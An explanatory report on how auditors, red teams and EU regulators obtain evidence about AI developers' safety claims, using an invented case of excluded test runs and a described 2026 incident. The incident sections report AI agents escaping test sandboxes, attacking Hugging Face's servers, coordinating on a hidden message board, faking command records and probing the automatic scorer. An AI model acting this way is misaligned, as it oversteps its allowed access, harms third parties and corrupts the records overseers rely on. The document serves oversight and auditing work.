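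The examiner also has to find out what "faulty" meant, because different faults distort the count in different directions. If someone had left an administrator's password in a file on the practice network, a success there may reveal little about the model's ability to break into a real network, and the developer could fairly exclude it, along with any failures on the same network. If the model's tools crashed before it could begin, the run is logged as a failure even though the model never attempted the task.

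Suppose 100 of the excluded runs crashed in this way, and the other 50, including the three successes, were sound. Then the model succeeded three times in 100 real attempts, and the upper bound is about 7.6%, which is higher than the 5.8% the developer published. So the examiner should not accept the developer's figure merely because it was published, or 3.8% merely because it uses every run.

The examiner can ask for the fault recorded against each of the 150 excluded runs and the rule that made it a reason for exclusion. Asking how many of the 50 counted runs had the same faults is just as important, because if staff looked for faults only after a success, they will have removed successes and kept equally flawed failures.

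The order of the questions matters here. If the examiner had asked only, "How many of the runs in your safety case succeeded?", the developer could truthfully have answered "none".

### Graded queries in nuclear regulation

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation grades its questions when it assesses a new reactor design. The office uses a regulatory query to ask the company for clarification or more information, which does not imply that anything is wrong. A regulatory observation identifies a potential shortfall that requires new work to resolve, and the company replies with a plan for that work. A regulatory issue identifies a shortfall serious enough to prevent the office from accepting the design.

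The grades let assessors ask many routine questions without making each one sound like an accusation. They also give the company a reason to answer promptly, because an unresolved query can be raised to a more serious grade. In the network example, asking for the total number of runs would be a query. Discovering 150 uncounted runs would justify an observation, with an instruction to classify every run again. The three successes might be an issue if the release depended on the claim that the model could not carry out the attack.

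An AI examiner could easily copy the grades, but they work in the nuclear industry partly because the office can refuse to accept a design. Nuclear companies also know in advance how the regulator will judge their evidence. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) cite the office's published Safety Assessment Principles as a model for the guidance that AI regulators should write. An AI examiner would also have less time. Assessing a reactor design usually takes years, whereas an AI developer may have replaced its model before the first observation is resolved.

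### Arguing the opposite case

Clymer and colleagues propose putting AI systems "on trial". Regulators would review the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case", in which a third-party red team argues that the system is dangerous, and would decide after reading both.

The proposal responds to a weakness in ordinary review. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that safety arguments often omit important dangers and that evaluators may not notice. They also cite Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a British military Nimrod aircraft and recommended replacing safety cases with risk cases so that reviewers would concentrate on how things could fail. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to fund competent red teams so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. The two sides would exchange arguments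 several times and meet in person, as experts do at US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees. Those committees often admit the public, vote formally and put on the record any discussion that does not involve sensitive intellectual property.

An opponent is likely to ask questions that a neutral reviewer would not think of. In the network example, a red team trying to show that the model is dangerous would start with the run that came closest to success and ask what would have changed if the model had had one better tool. Barrett and colleagues did something similar in writing three counter-cases against DeepMind's argument. They argued that the company relied too heavily on its test results, that it had not specified what human oversight involved in practice, and that testing a product cannot make up for a lack of assurance about the organisation that builds it. The second counter-case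 leads to factual questions, such as how many model outputs each human reviewer checks in a day.

The work is labor-intensive. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on a single round of review. Advocates also have an incentive to exaggerate, so evaluators may end up with two partial accounts instead of one. A red team can argue only from the evidence it has seen. Without the list of 200 runs, it would have left the three successes out of its risk case, just as the safety case did.

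### Fixed questionnaires

The easiest approach is to send every developer the same questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Each indicator has a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. Of the 100, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it afterwards.

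The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the latest score is not directly comparable with the 2024 one because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that the index measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is.

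The index offers some evidence that fixed questions can lead companies to disclose new information. In 2024, when the researchers first asked companies to submit their own reports, each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Asking every company the same questions also makes industry-wide gaps easy to find. In 2025, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model, which can inflate the scores.

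The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines public documents with a survey of 34 questions, most of them multiple choice. Five of the nine companies replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies replied for the previous edition, so the response rate fell from about 63% to 56%.

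Even those figures overstate how much the companies answered. The institute allowed them to skip any question that was difficult or inconvenient. Google DeepMind and Z.ai both skipped the whistleblowing section, which contained 16 of the 34 questions, by choosing "No changes since last year".

A multiple-choice list can also leave an answer unclear. One question asked companies which concerns their whistleblowing policy explicitly covers. Anthropic and Meta ticked every concern on the list, including misleading statements to outsiders about what a model can do. OpenAI ticked all but that one. Its policy may not cover such statements, or the person filling in the form may have been unsure. If the survey had required "yes", "no" or "unknown, because" for each item, readers would know which. They would still have to take the answer on trust, since the institute cannot independently verify what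 companies report.

### Box-ticking and essays

The usual objection to fixed questions is that companies learn to satisfy the form. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become bureaucratic exercises in confirming what the company already believes, and a questionnaire can become the same kind of exercise more quickly. One indicator in the transparency index is whether a developer evaluates its model's risks before release and discloses the evaluations at release. The developer in the network example could plausibly claim the point for that indicator by publishing its 50 failures.

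Open questions let a developer choose what to leave out. Asked to "describe your approach to testing for cyber risk", it can write ten accurate pages about its values, experts and commitment to improvement. The examiner can't compare that answer with another company's or easily show that any of it is false.

In the network example, the examiner needed both kinds of question. The 150 exclusions came out through a standard question about the total number of runs, which any examiner could have asked any developer. But nobody drafting a form in advance would have thought to ask how a run too faulty to count had succeeded. An examiner can use fixed questions for totals, dates and names, then write the open questions after reading the answers. The fixed questions will need revising as developers learn which answers are rewarded. However, each revision makes it harder to compare one year's answers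 with the last, as the transparency index found in 2025.

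## What auditors and evaluators obtain by agreement

An auditor who works by agreement has no power to compel an answer. If the contract covers only the 50 runs in the invented developer's safety case, the auditor can still ask about the other 150, but the developer can decline without breaking any promise. What the auditor learns therefore depends heavily on terms the two sides settle before the auditor sees any evidence.

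### From contract to report

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside assessments of AI developers work now and how its authors think audits should work. It defines an audit as independent verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. The co-authors include staff of Apollo Research and of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and assesses their risks. Some co-authors therefore have first-hand knowledge of the contracts for such assessments, and some work for organisations that could gain from a larger market for audits.

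Developers and evaluators negotiate each contract separately and rarely publish its terms, and some don't disclose who the evaluator was. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms, partly to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing models before release. The AI Evaluator Forum has drafted a standard for such agreements, AEF-1, which covers the evaluator's identity, the scope, the limits on access and any constraints on publication.

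The contract first sets the scope, which can be very narrow. In 2025 OpenAI asked METR to review its tests of whether a malicious user could retrain gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, until it crossed OpenAI's danger thresholds. METR (2025) could make a recommendation only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR still made 17 recommendations. An evaluator can improve a test under such a rule, but cannot recommend a better one that would take two months. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be free to widen the scope during the work, because important problems may become apparent only then.

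The contract then sets which documents, staff and models the auditor can access, and how. A developer that worries about leaks can have auditors work in its offices or on laptops it monitors, or show the most sensitive material only to a few members of the team under a stricter confidentiality agreement. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to look at or keep the questions without permission. Confidentiality terms bind only the parties, so they don't bind the US Federal Trade Commission, which plans to question METR.

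The developer usually reads a draft of the auditor's report before publication, and may correct errors that the auditor could not have noticed or press for gentler conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would limit this review to set points in the process. The auditor would record the developer's objections, explain in the final record how it dealt with them, and take unresolved disputes to arbitration. The developer's board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. The report's section on scope would disclose any access the developer had refused.

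### Four levels of assurance

A reader needs to know how much confidence an audit gives in its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, each of which includes all the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could conclude | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an ordinary programming interface, with safety filters on or off; written representations; interviews with key staff about governance | Testing over three weeks produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
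| 2, moderate: at least months | Part of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; records of decisions; interviews across several departments | The auditor repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high: several years | The whole model; any system or decision; internal messages about safety; full accounts of computing use | The company has had no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
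| 4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways of evading detection |

The example conclusion at the first level has the same weakness as "we found no evidence of deception" because its value depends on how hard the auditor looked. At the second level, the auditor states what it did and what it confirmed, which another auditor with the same access could check.

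In the network-attack example, a first-level auditor would run its own tests and largely accept the developer's word about the 50 failures. A second-level auditor would see samples of the test logs, and what it learned would depend on how it drew them. If it picked ten runs at random from all 200, the chance that none came from the 150 excluded runs would be less than one in a million. The chance that at least one of the ten was a success would be only about 14%:

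1 − (190 × 189 × 188) / (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 0.14

The auditor would almost certainly discover that the developer had excluded runs, but would probably have to ask for the remaining runs to find the successes. If the developer let the auditor sample only from the 50 counted runs, the auditor would discover neither the exclusions nor the successes. A third-level auditor could compare the list of runs with records of computing use and might notice that the list was too short.

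Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They loosely estimate that the first would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the second $1 million or more, and the others several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought the third level might be feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if large investments began soon. They acknowledge that a first-level engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other industries.

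### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has several times let METR review the company's argument that its models are safe. The first review concerned sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It shared drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR agreed with its assessment. Only a reviewer who sees both versions can judge whether the public one leaves out something that would change a reader's mind.

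In March 2026 METR reviewed the sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again using an unredacted text and other non-public material. It published separate reviews of two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. In its review of the second version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

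The sharpest disagreement came in May, over Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". METR was judging the argument, and the risk may still be low. The review is still useful evidence about reviews by agreement, because METR published an unwelcome conclusion about a company whose cooperation it needed for later reviews.

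METR published its March and May reviews before Anthropic had updated the public report, so it could not check the updated version. METR (2026) said it expected the public version to match the anticipated changes in content, if not in exact wording, and promised another review if a difference affected its opinions. A reader has to compare the final text with METR's description to know which argument METR assessed.

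These reviews also start from the developer's argument. METR distinguishes them from a full assessment, in which the outsider builds its own case for or against safety. If Anthropic overlooked a danger and the documents it shared didn't mention that danger, a reviewer would have to think of it unaided. In early 2026 METR tried something closer to a full assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four companies gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than it had in earlier work of this kind.

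### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which use tools and work through tasks on their own, in sandboxes designed to keep them off the internet. Some agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. On 29 July it agreed to an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems under control, and the investigators started work that evening.

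METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually open account of how the investigators got their evidence. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. The records they had to analyse grew with each visit. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

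| Visit | Records | What the investigators could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' work and 150,000 entries from a message board the agents had made; later about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million message entries | No confident conclusions, because they did not know how complete the records were |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time and explanations of how OpenAI had selected them | The transcripts probably covered a minority of the activity in the attack |
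| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, partly overlapping with the earlier set, which OpenAI chose with a simple keyword search | The records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July |

The investigators tested completeness by choosing 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. After the second visit, 15 of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. After the third visit, the investigators could match 99 of 100 messages to an agent in their records. METR estimated that those agents had written "well over 95%" of the messages. The sample alone supports a lower bound of about 95.3%, at 95% confidence,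 so "well over" is slightly stronger than the test warrants, though the true share could easily be 99%. The figure of a little over 90% is lower because many transcripts had missing pieces.

This is the same problem as with the 150 excluded runs. The first transcripts were genuine, but OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in. An investigator who accepted them as the whole record would have misjudged the size and organisation of the attack. METR found the gap because it could compare the transcripts with a second record, the message board.

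This investigation produced the best-known facts about the attack: about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Until then, people had believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) described them as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks.

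The two accounts also differ on tampering. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had successfully faked the record of a command or its output. All the cases it found were small experiments that were easy to spot. OpenAI stated that no tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from the one METR received. To settle the matter, an examiner would ask OpenAI which log the graders and monitors each read.

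OpenAI disclosed other facts that METR had no authority to investigate. Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had been leaving messages for one another since May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using a software repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. OpenAI volunteered this last fact, one of the most damaging in either report. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its investigation did not extend to checking it. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but did so through its outside lawyers, which put CrowdStrike in a different position from METR.

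According to The Decoder, METR had said in July that an independent investigation of this kind would need, among other things, to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators interviewed staff and eventually saw nearly complete transcripts. They could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the attack. The investigation's scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

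There was also too much material for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. Some of the main counts depend on the agents' work. The figure of about 700 attackers came from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts, and METR found that a similar sweep for faked commands had missed several cases.

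### What a signed statement adds

When METR could not check a claim, it often wrote that OpenAI had "stated" or "attested" it. For example, OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted and that METR was missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. METR noticed no sign of redaction, but it had seen only one transcript from the ten days before the main test, so the second assurance rests almost entirely on OpenAI's word.

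Financial auditors call assurances like these "written representations". International Standard on Auditing 580, which auditors in many countries follow, requires auditors to obtain them from a company's management. The managers state in a letter that they have met their responsibility for the accounts, given the auditor all the relevant information and access they agreed to give, and recorded every transaction. The auditor can ask for further statements on particular matters, such as whether the company plans to close a factory. The letter must be dated as close as possible to the date of the audit report, but not after it.

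Auditors collect these letters partly because some facts are hard to establish otherwise. An auditor can examine every invoice in a file and still not know whether there are others elsewhere, and managers' plans and intentions may not be written down. Having to sign also gives managers a reason to ask their staff before answering, and makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody asked them. A refusal is also informative, and if management will not give the core statements, or the auditor seriously doubts management's integrity, the standard requires the auditor to decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

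Under the same standard, written representations are necessary evidence but are never sufficient on their own. The people who sign them are those whose work the auditor is checking, and they may lie or be mistaken about what happened elsewhere in the company. For the same reason, even when the representations are reliable, the auditor must still collect the other evidence it would have sought without them. By this measure, the first assurance level in Brundage and colleagues' scheme is weak, because auditors at that level take the company's representations largely at face value.

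A similar letter for a safety case would deal mainly with completeness and with changes since the tests. In the network-attack example, the managers might state that:

- they have given the auditor a list of every run that staff started, including runs they excluded, and every log that still exists;
- they have disclosed every occasion they know of on which any version of the model completed the attack, inside or outside the formal tests;
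- they have disclosed every written objection to the release, and every internal use of the model before it;
- nobody has changed the model, its tools or its safeguards since the tests, except as the letter describes;
- they know of nothing that happened between the last test and the date of the letter that contradicts the safety case.

The head of safety could sign the statement about objections, but the engineer who keeps the logs is better placed to sign the one about runs. The wording matters as much as who signs. The developer with 150 excluded runs could truthfully sign a letter saying that it had supplied "all valid runs", but it would have to disclose those 150 to truthfully sign the first statement on this list.

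An auditor should then look for evidence that contradicts the letter. METR did this on a small scale when it reconstructed the times of agents' actions from clues in the transcripts and asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 of them. The reconstructions were accurate to within a few minutes. Because METR had made its estimates first, the comparison tested OpenAI's answers as well as METR's method.

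### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic committed to doing so whether or not others followed. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to match the commitment. By November OpenAI had agreed on its terms with Apollo Research, including the rule on attesting to what employees say.

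An embedded evaluator could avoid some of the difficulties METR had at OpenAI. It would already know how the company keeps its records, and it might see an alert like the one on 27 June in time to stop the test. But it would depend on the company's goodwill for as long as it worked there, whereas METR did so for six days.

The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, unlike the audits that some state laws require. How much an auditor can establish under the accord will depend on access. An "external auditor" could spend three weeks testing through a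 programming interface or a year reading internal decisions, but only the second could show whether a company had followed its own rules.

### Who chooses the questions

Critics of audits by agreement mainly object that the developer decides what the auditor examines and when. OpenAI chose the dates for METR's investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the messages in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The agreement limited METR to seven questions. OpenAI had requested one of them, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The scope did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether it responded properly.

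OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It let METR quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although METR's private report had contained more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR also acknowledged that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

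One argument for agreement is that it gets investigators in sooner and shows them more than compulsion would. The case for speed is strong. METR was inside OpenAI nine days after the company discovered that its agents were linked to the attack, and published 37 days after the discovery. The investigators read the agents' private reasoning and questioned researchers who were still working out what had happened. People answering a subpoena are likely to be more guarded, and their lawyers may answer for them.

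The case that agreement gives auditors deeper access than compulsion is weaker. Nobody has carried out a compulsory investigation of the same attack to compare with METR's access. METR saw a great deal of material relevant to its seven questions but very little about anything else. The public examples of voluntary access come from willing companies, so they are weak evidence of what a reluctant company would allow.

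An auditor working under an agreement has some leverage because it can publish what it could not establish. On 3 August METR asked OpenAI for broader records but offered to continue without them if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI initially chose that option. Ten days later, after METR had reported that it might be missing important events and OpenAI's own check had confirmed the gap, OpenAI was preparing to supply most of what METR wanted. A contract that guarantees the auditor's right to list the records it requested and did not receive would protect this leverage without slowing the audit much. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason.

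That leverage works best on questions already within the scope. METR could press OpenAI for more transcripts because its conclusions about the agents depended on them. It had no similar reason to ask who advised against stopping the test on 27 June, what that person knew about the message board, or who else saw the alert. The agreement did not require OpenAI to answer those questions.

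## What the European Commission can require

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, question a developer in writing and fine the company for a misleading answer. The Commission can ask questions that fell outside OpenAI's agreement with METR. Its AI Office does most of the work and has about 125 staff, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

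The rules cover developers that put general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models, which the AI Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test the models, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

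### Written questions

The Commission's main tool is the request for information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it can ask for the documents that the Act already requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

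The word "incomplete" matters most to an examiner, because most evasive answers are true but leave something out. Whether an answer is incomplete depends on the question. In the network-attack example, a reply that omitted the 150 excluded runs would be plainly incomplete if the Commission had asked for every run, but arguably not if it had asked only for "results".

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it sends a request. Officials can use the dialogue to learn which records the company keeps and what its staff call them.

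The people who legally represent the company must supply the answer, or its lawyers may do so on its behalf. The company remains fully responsible if its lawyers' answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading, so it can't blame a false answer on a law firm that never saw the run log. The Commission cannot choose who replies. If it asks which engineer excluded the 150 runs and under what rule, the answer may come from a lawyer who has spoken to the engineer. EU case law on self-incrimination, rather than Article 91, determines whether a company may decline a question that would make it confess to a breach.

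### Access to the model

The Commission can learn from written answers what a developer's staff did, but it may need to test the model to find out what the model can do. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. In both cases, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

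Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers that run it, and the means to inspect and change its state during a test. Access may match or exceed what the developer gives its own employees. The developer must also remove technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. As written, this is far more access than auditors get through the ordinary programming interface they use at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels. However, it covers the model and not the company's messages or minutes, so evaluators could not learn from the weights of the models that attacked Hugging Face who saw the alert on 27 June.

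The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging that could record the Commission's tests, but only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This keeps the test questions secret. It also leaves the developer without its own record to use in challenging a result, so a dispute about a test would have to be settled from the Commission's logs.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. When it does, it must take into account any contracts they have had with the developer, or with another developer, over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not automatically exclude experts with such contracts, but the Commission would have to weigh relationships like Apollo Research's embedded work at OpenAI. The organisations with the most experience of testing these models have often gained it under contract with the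 companies that make them.

US law may also limit what the Commission can obtain. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. The New Indian Express links the delay to US export control orders and quotes an unnamed EU official who admitted that the problem could recur. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers in June. Even with them, it may request access that a US order prohibits the developer from giving.

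### From preliminary findings to a fine

The Commission can use all these powers without opening formal proceedings. It needs formal proceedings to impose a fine, but they give it no further means of finding facts. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds at first sight (prima facie) that the developer has broken the Act.

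Before the Commission can fine a developer, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading, and must come with proof that whoever submits it may act for the company. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply gives an examiner more statements on the record. For example, a developer accused of leaving out 150 runs has to dispute the number or explain it.

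The company can ask to see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the evidence without redactions, but may not pass it on to their client. The Commission does not disclose its internal papers.

When the Commission requests information from a developer, it may already have heard from others, such as a company that the developer's AI agents broke into or an employee who used the AI Office's whistleblower tool. The developer does not know what they said, so it cannot safely tailor its answer to what officials already know. METR lacked this advantage when it investigated OpenAI, because nearly all its evidence came from OpenAI.

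Under Article 101, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can fine a developer that has intentionally or negligently broken its duties under the Act. It can also fine one that has ignored a request, refused access to a model, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own". The Commission could therefore punish a false statement about a test without proving that the test was inadequate. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

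The Commission has to show intent or negligence, so a developer that makes an honest mistake is safer if it can describe a careful search. "We found no other successful runs after searching these four systems" is a better answer for both sides than "there were none".

The Commission has five years from the conduct to fine a company for a misleading answer. Each new request restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

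### Interviews and inspections

Articles 91 and 92 do not give the Commission the power to interview a developer's staff or enter its offices, and neither does the implementing regulation. However, Fortune (2026), in an Associated Press report, wrote that the Commission "reserves the right to interview AI company staff during investigations". This may refer to voluntary interviews, which staff can always agree to, or to a different part of the Act.

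The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, added Article 75a to the AI Act. An unofficial copy, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, lists powers that resemble those of competition investigators. Officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms, and ask staff for oral explanations and record the answers. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary.

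These powers concern AI systems, the products that companies build on models. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 75*, they cover only systems whose developer also made the underlying model and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. A chatbot that a developer builds on its own model would qualify, but an unreleased model in an internal test would be hard to fit into either category. Officials inspecting the chatbot's maker might come across records about the unreleased model, and Article 75a lets them use the information they collect for the purposes of the whole Act. The company could object that the inspection was a pretext. It could also keep the records in California, since officials may enter only premises in the EU.

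Legislators gave the Commission a fuller set of powers in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms.

| | AI Act: general-purpose models | AI Act: AI systems under Article 75a | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interviews | No power in the text | Officials can question staff during an inspection | Yes, with the person's consent; officials can also question staff during an inspection |
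| Entry to premises | No power in the text | Yes, in the EU | Yes |
| Maximum fine for misleading information | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher | 1% of turnover |

For general-purpose models, the Commission's lack of an inspection power matters more than its lack of an interview power, because a head of safety can decline an interview even under the Digital Markets Act. In an inspection, officials could copy the run log and ask the engineer about the 150 exclusions on the same morning. Without that power, they have to request the log, and the company has until the deadline to decide how to explain it.

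The Commission can impose a much larger fine for misleading answers about AI models than it can under the Digital Markets Act. A large fine deters a company only if someone is likely to discover that its answer was misleading, and inspections are a common way to do so.

### What a model report contains

When the Commission writes a request, it can draw on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A developer that has not signed must still meet its legal duties, but it can show that it does so in another way.

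Signatories must give the AI Office a model report by the time they put a model with systemic risk on the market. Much of the report is judgement, including the developer's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. Several parts are factual enough to check:

- the versions of the model that are on the market or in use, and the differences between them;
- how staff ran and scored each evaluation, and how they tried to draw out the model's full ability;
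- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
- the time, computing power and access that internal and outside testers had;
- the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for release would no longer hold.

The random samples let officials read what the model did instead of relying on the developer's score. Five is a small number, however. If the developer in the network-attack example drew five runs at random from all 200, the chance that at least one was a success would be only about 7%:

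1 − (195 × 194 × 193) / (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 0.07

The AI Office would have to ask for 126 of the 200 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. Samples from only the 50 counted runs would again not help. The code partly compensates by requiring developers to include any record that materially affects the understanding of a risk, as records of three successful attacks surely would. But the developer decides which records meet that test, so officials should ask how many runs the samples were drawn from and who drew them.

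Signatories also have to report serious incidents. Each report must include a timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and a root cause analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and the final one within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The developer must keep the documents for at least five years, so a company that told the Commission it had deleted them sooner would be admitting that it had broken the code.

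The weak point is the definition of a serious incident, which depends on harm, such as harm to people's health, their rights, property or the environment. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents took over a German wiki in 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody had shown measurable harm, and that a model which misbehaves without consequences "has no obvious reporting clock". OpenAI did not report a separate incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes Ruby software. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the Commission has admitted that this report, which the Act required, is missing. The absence of incident reports is therefore poor evidence that no incidents occurred.

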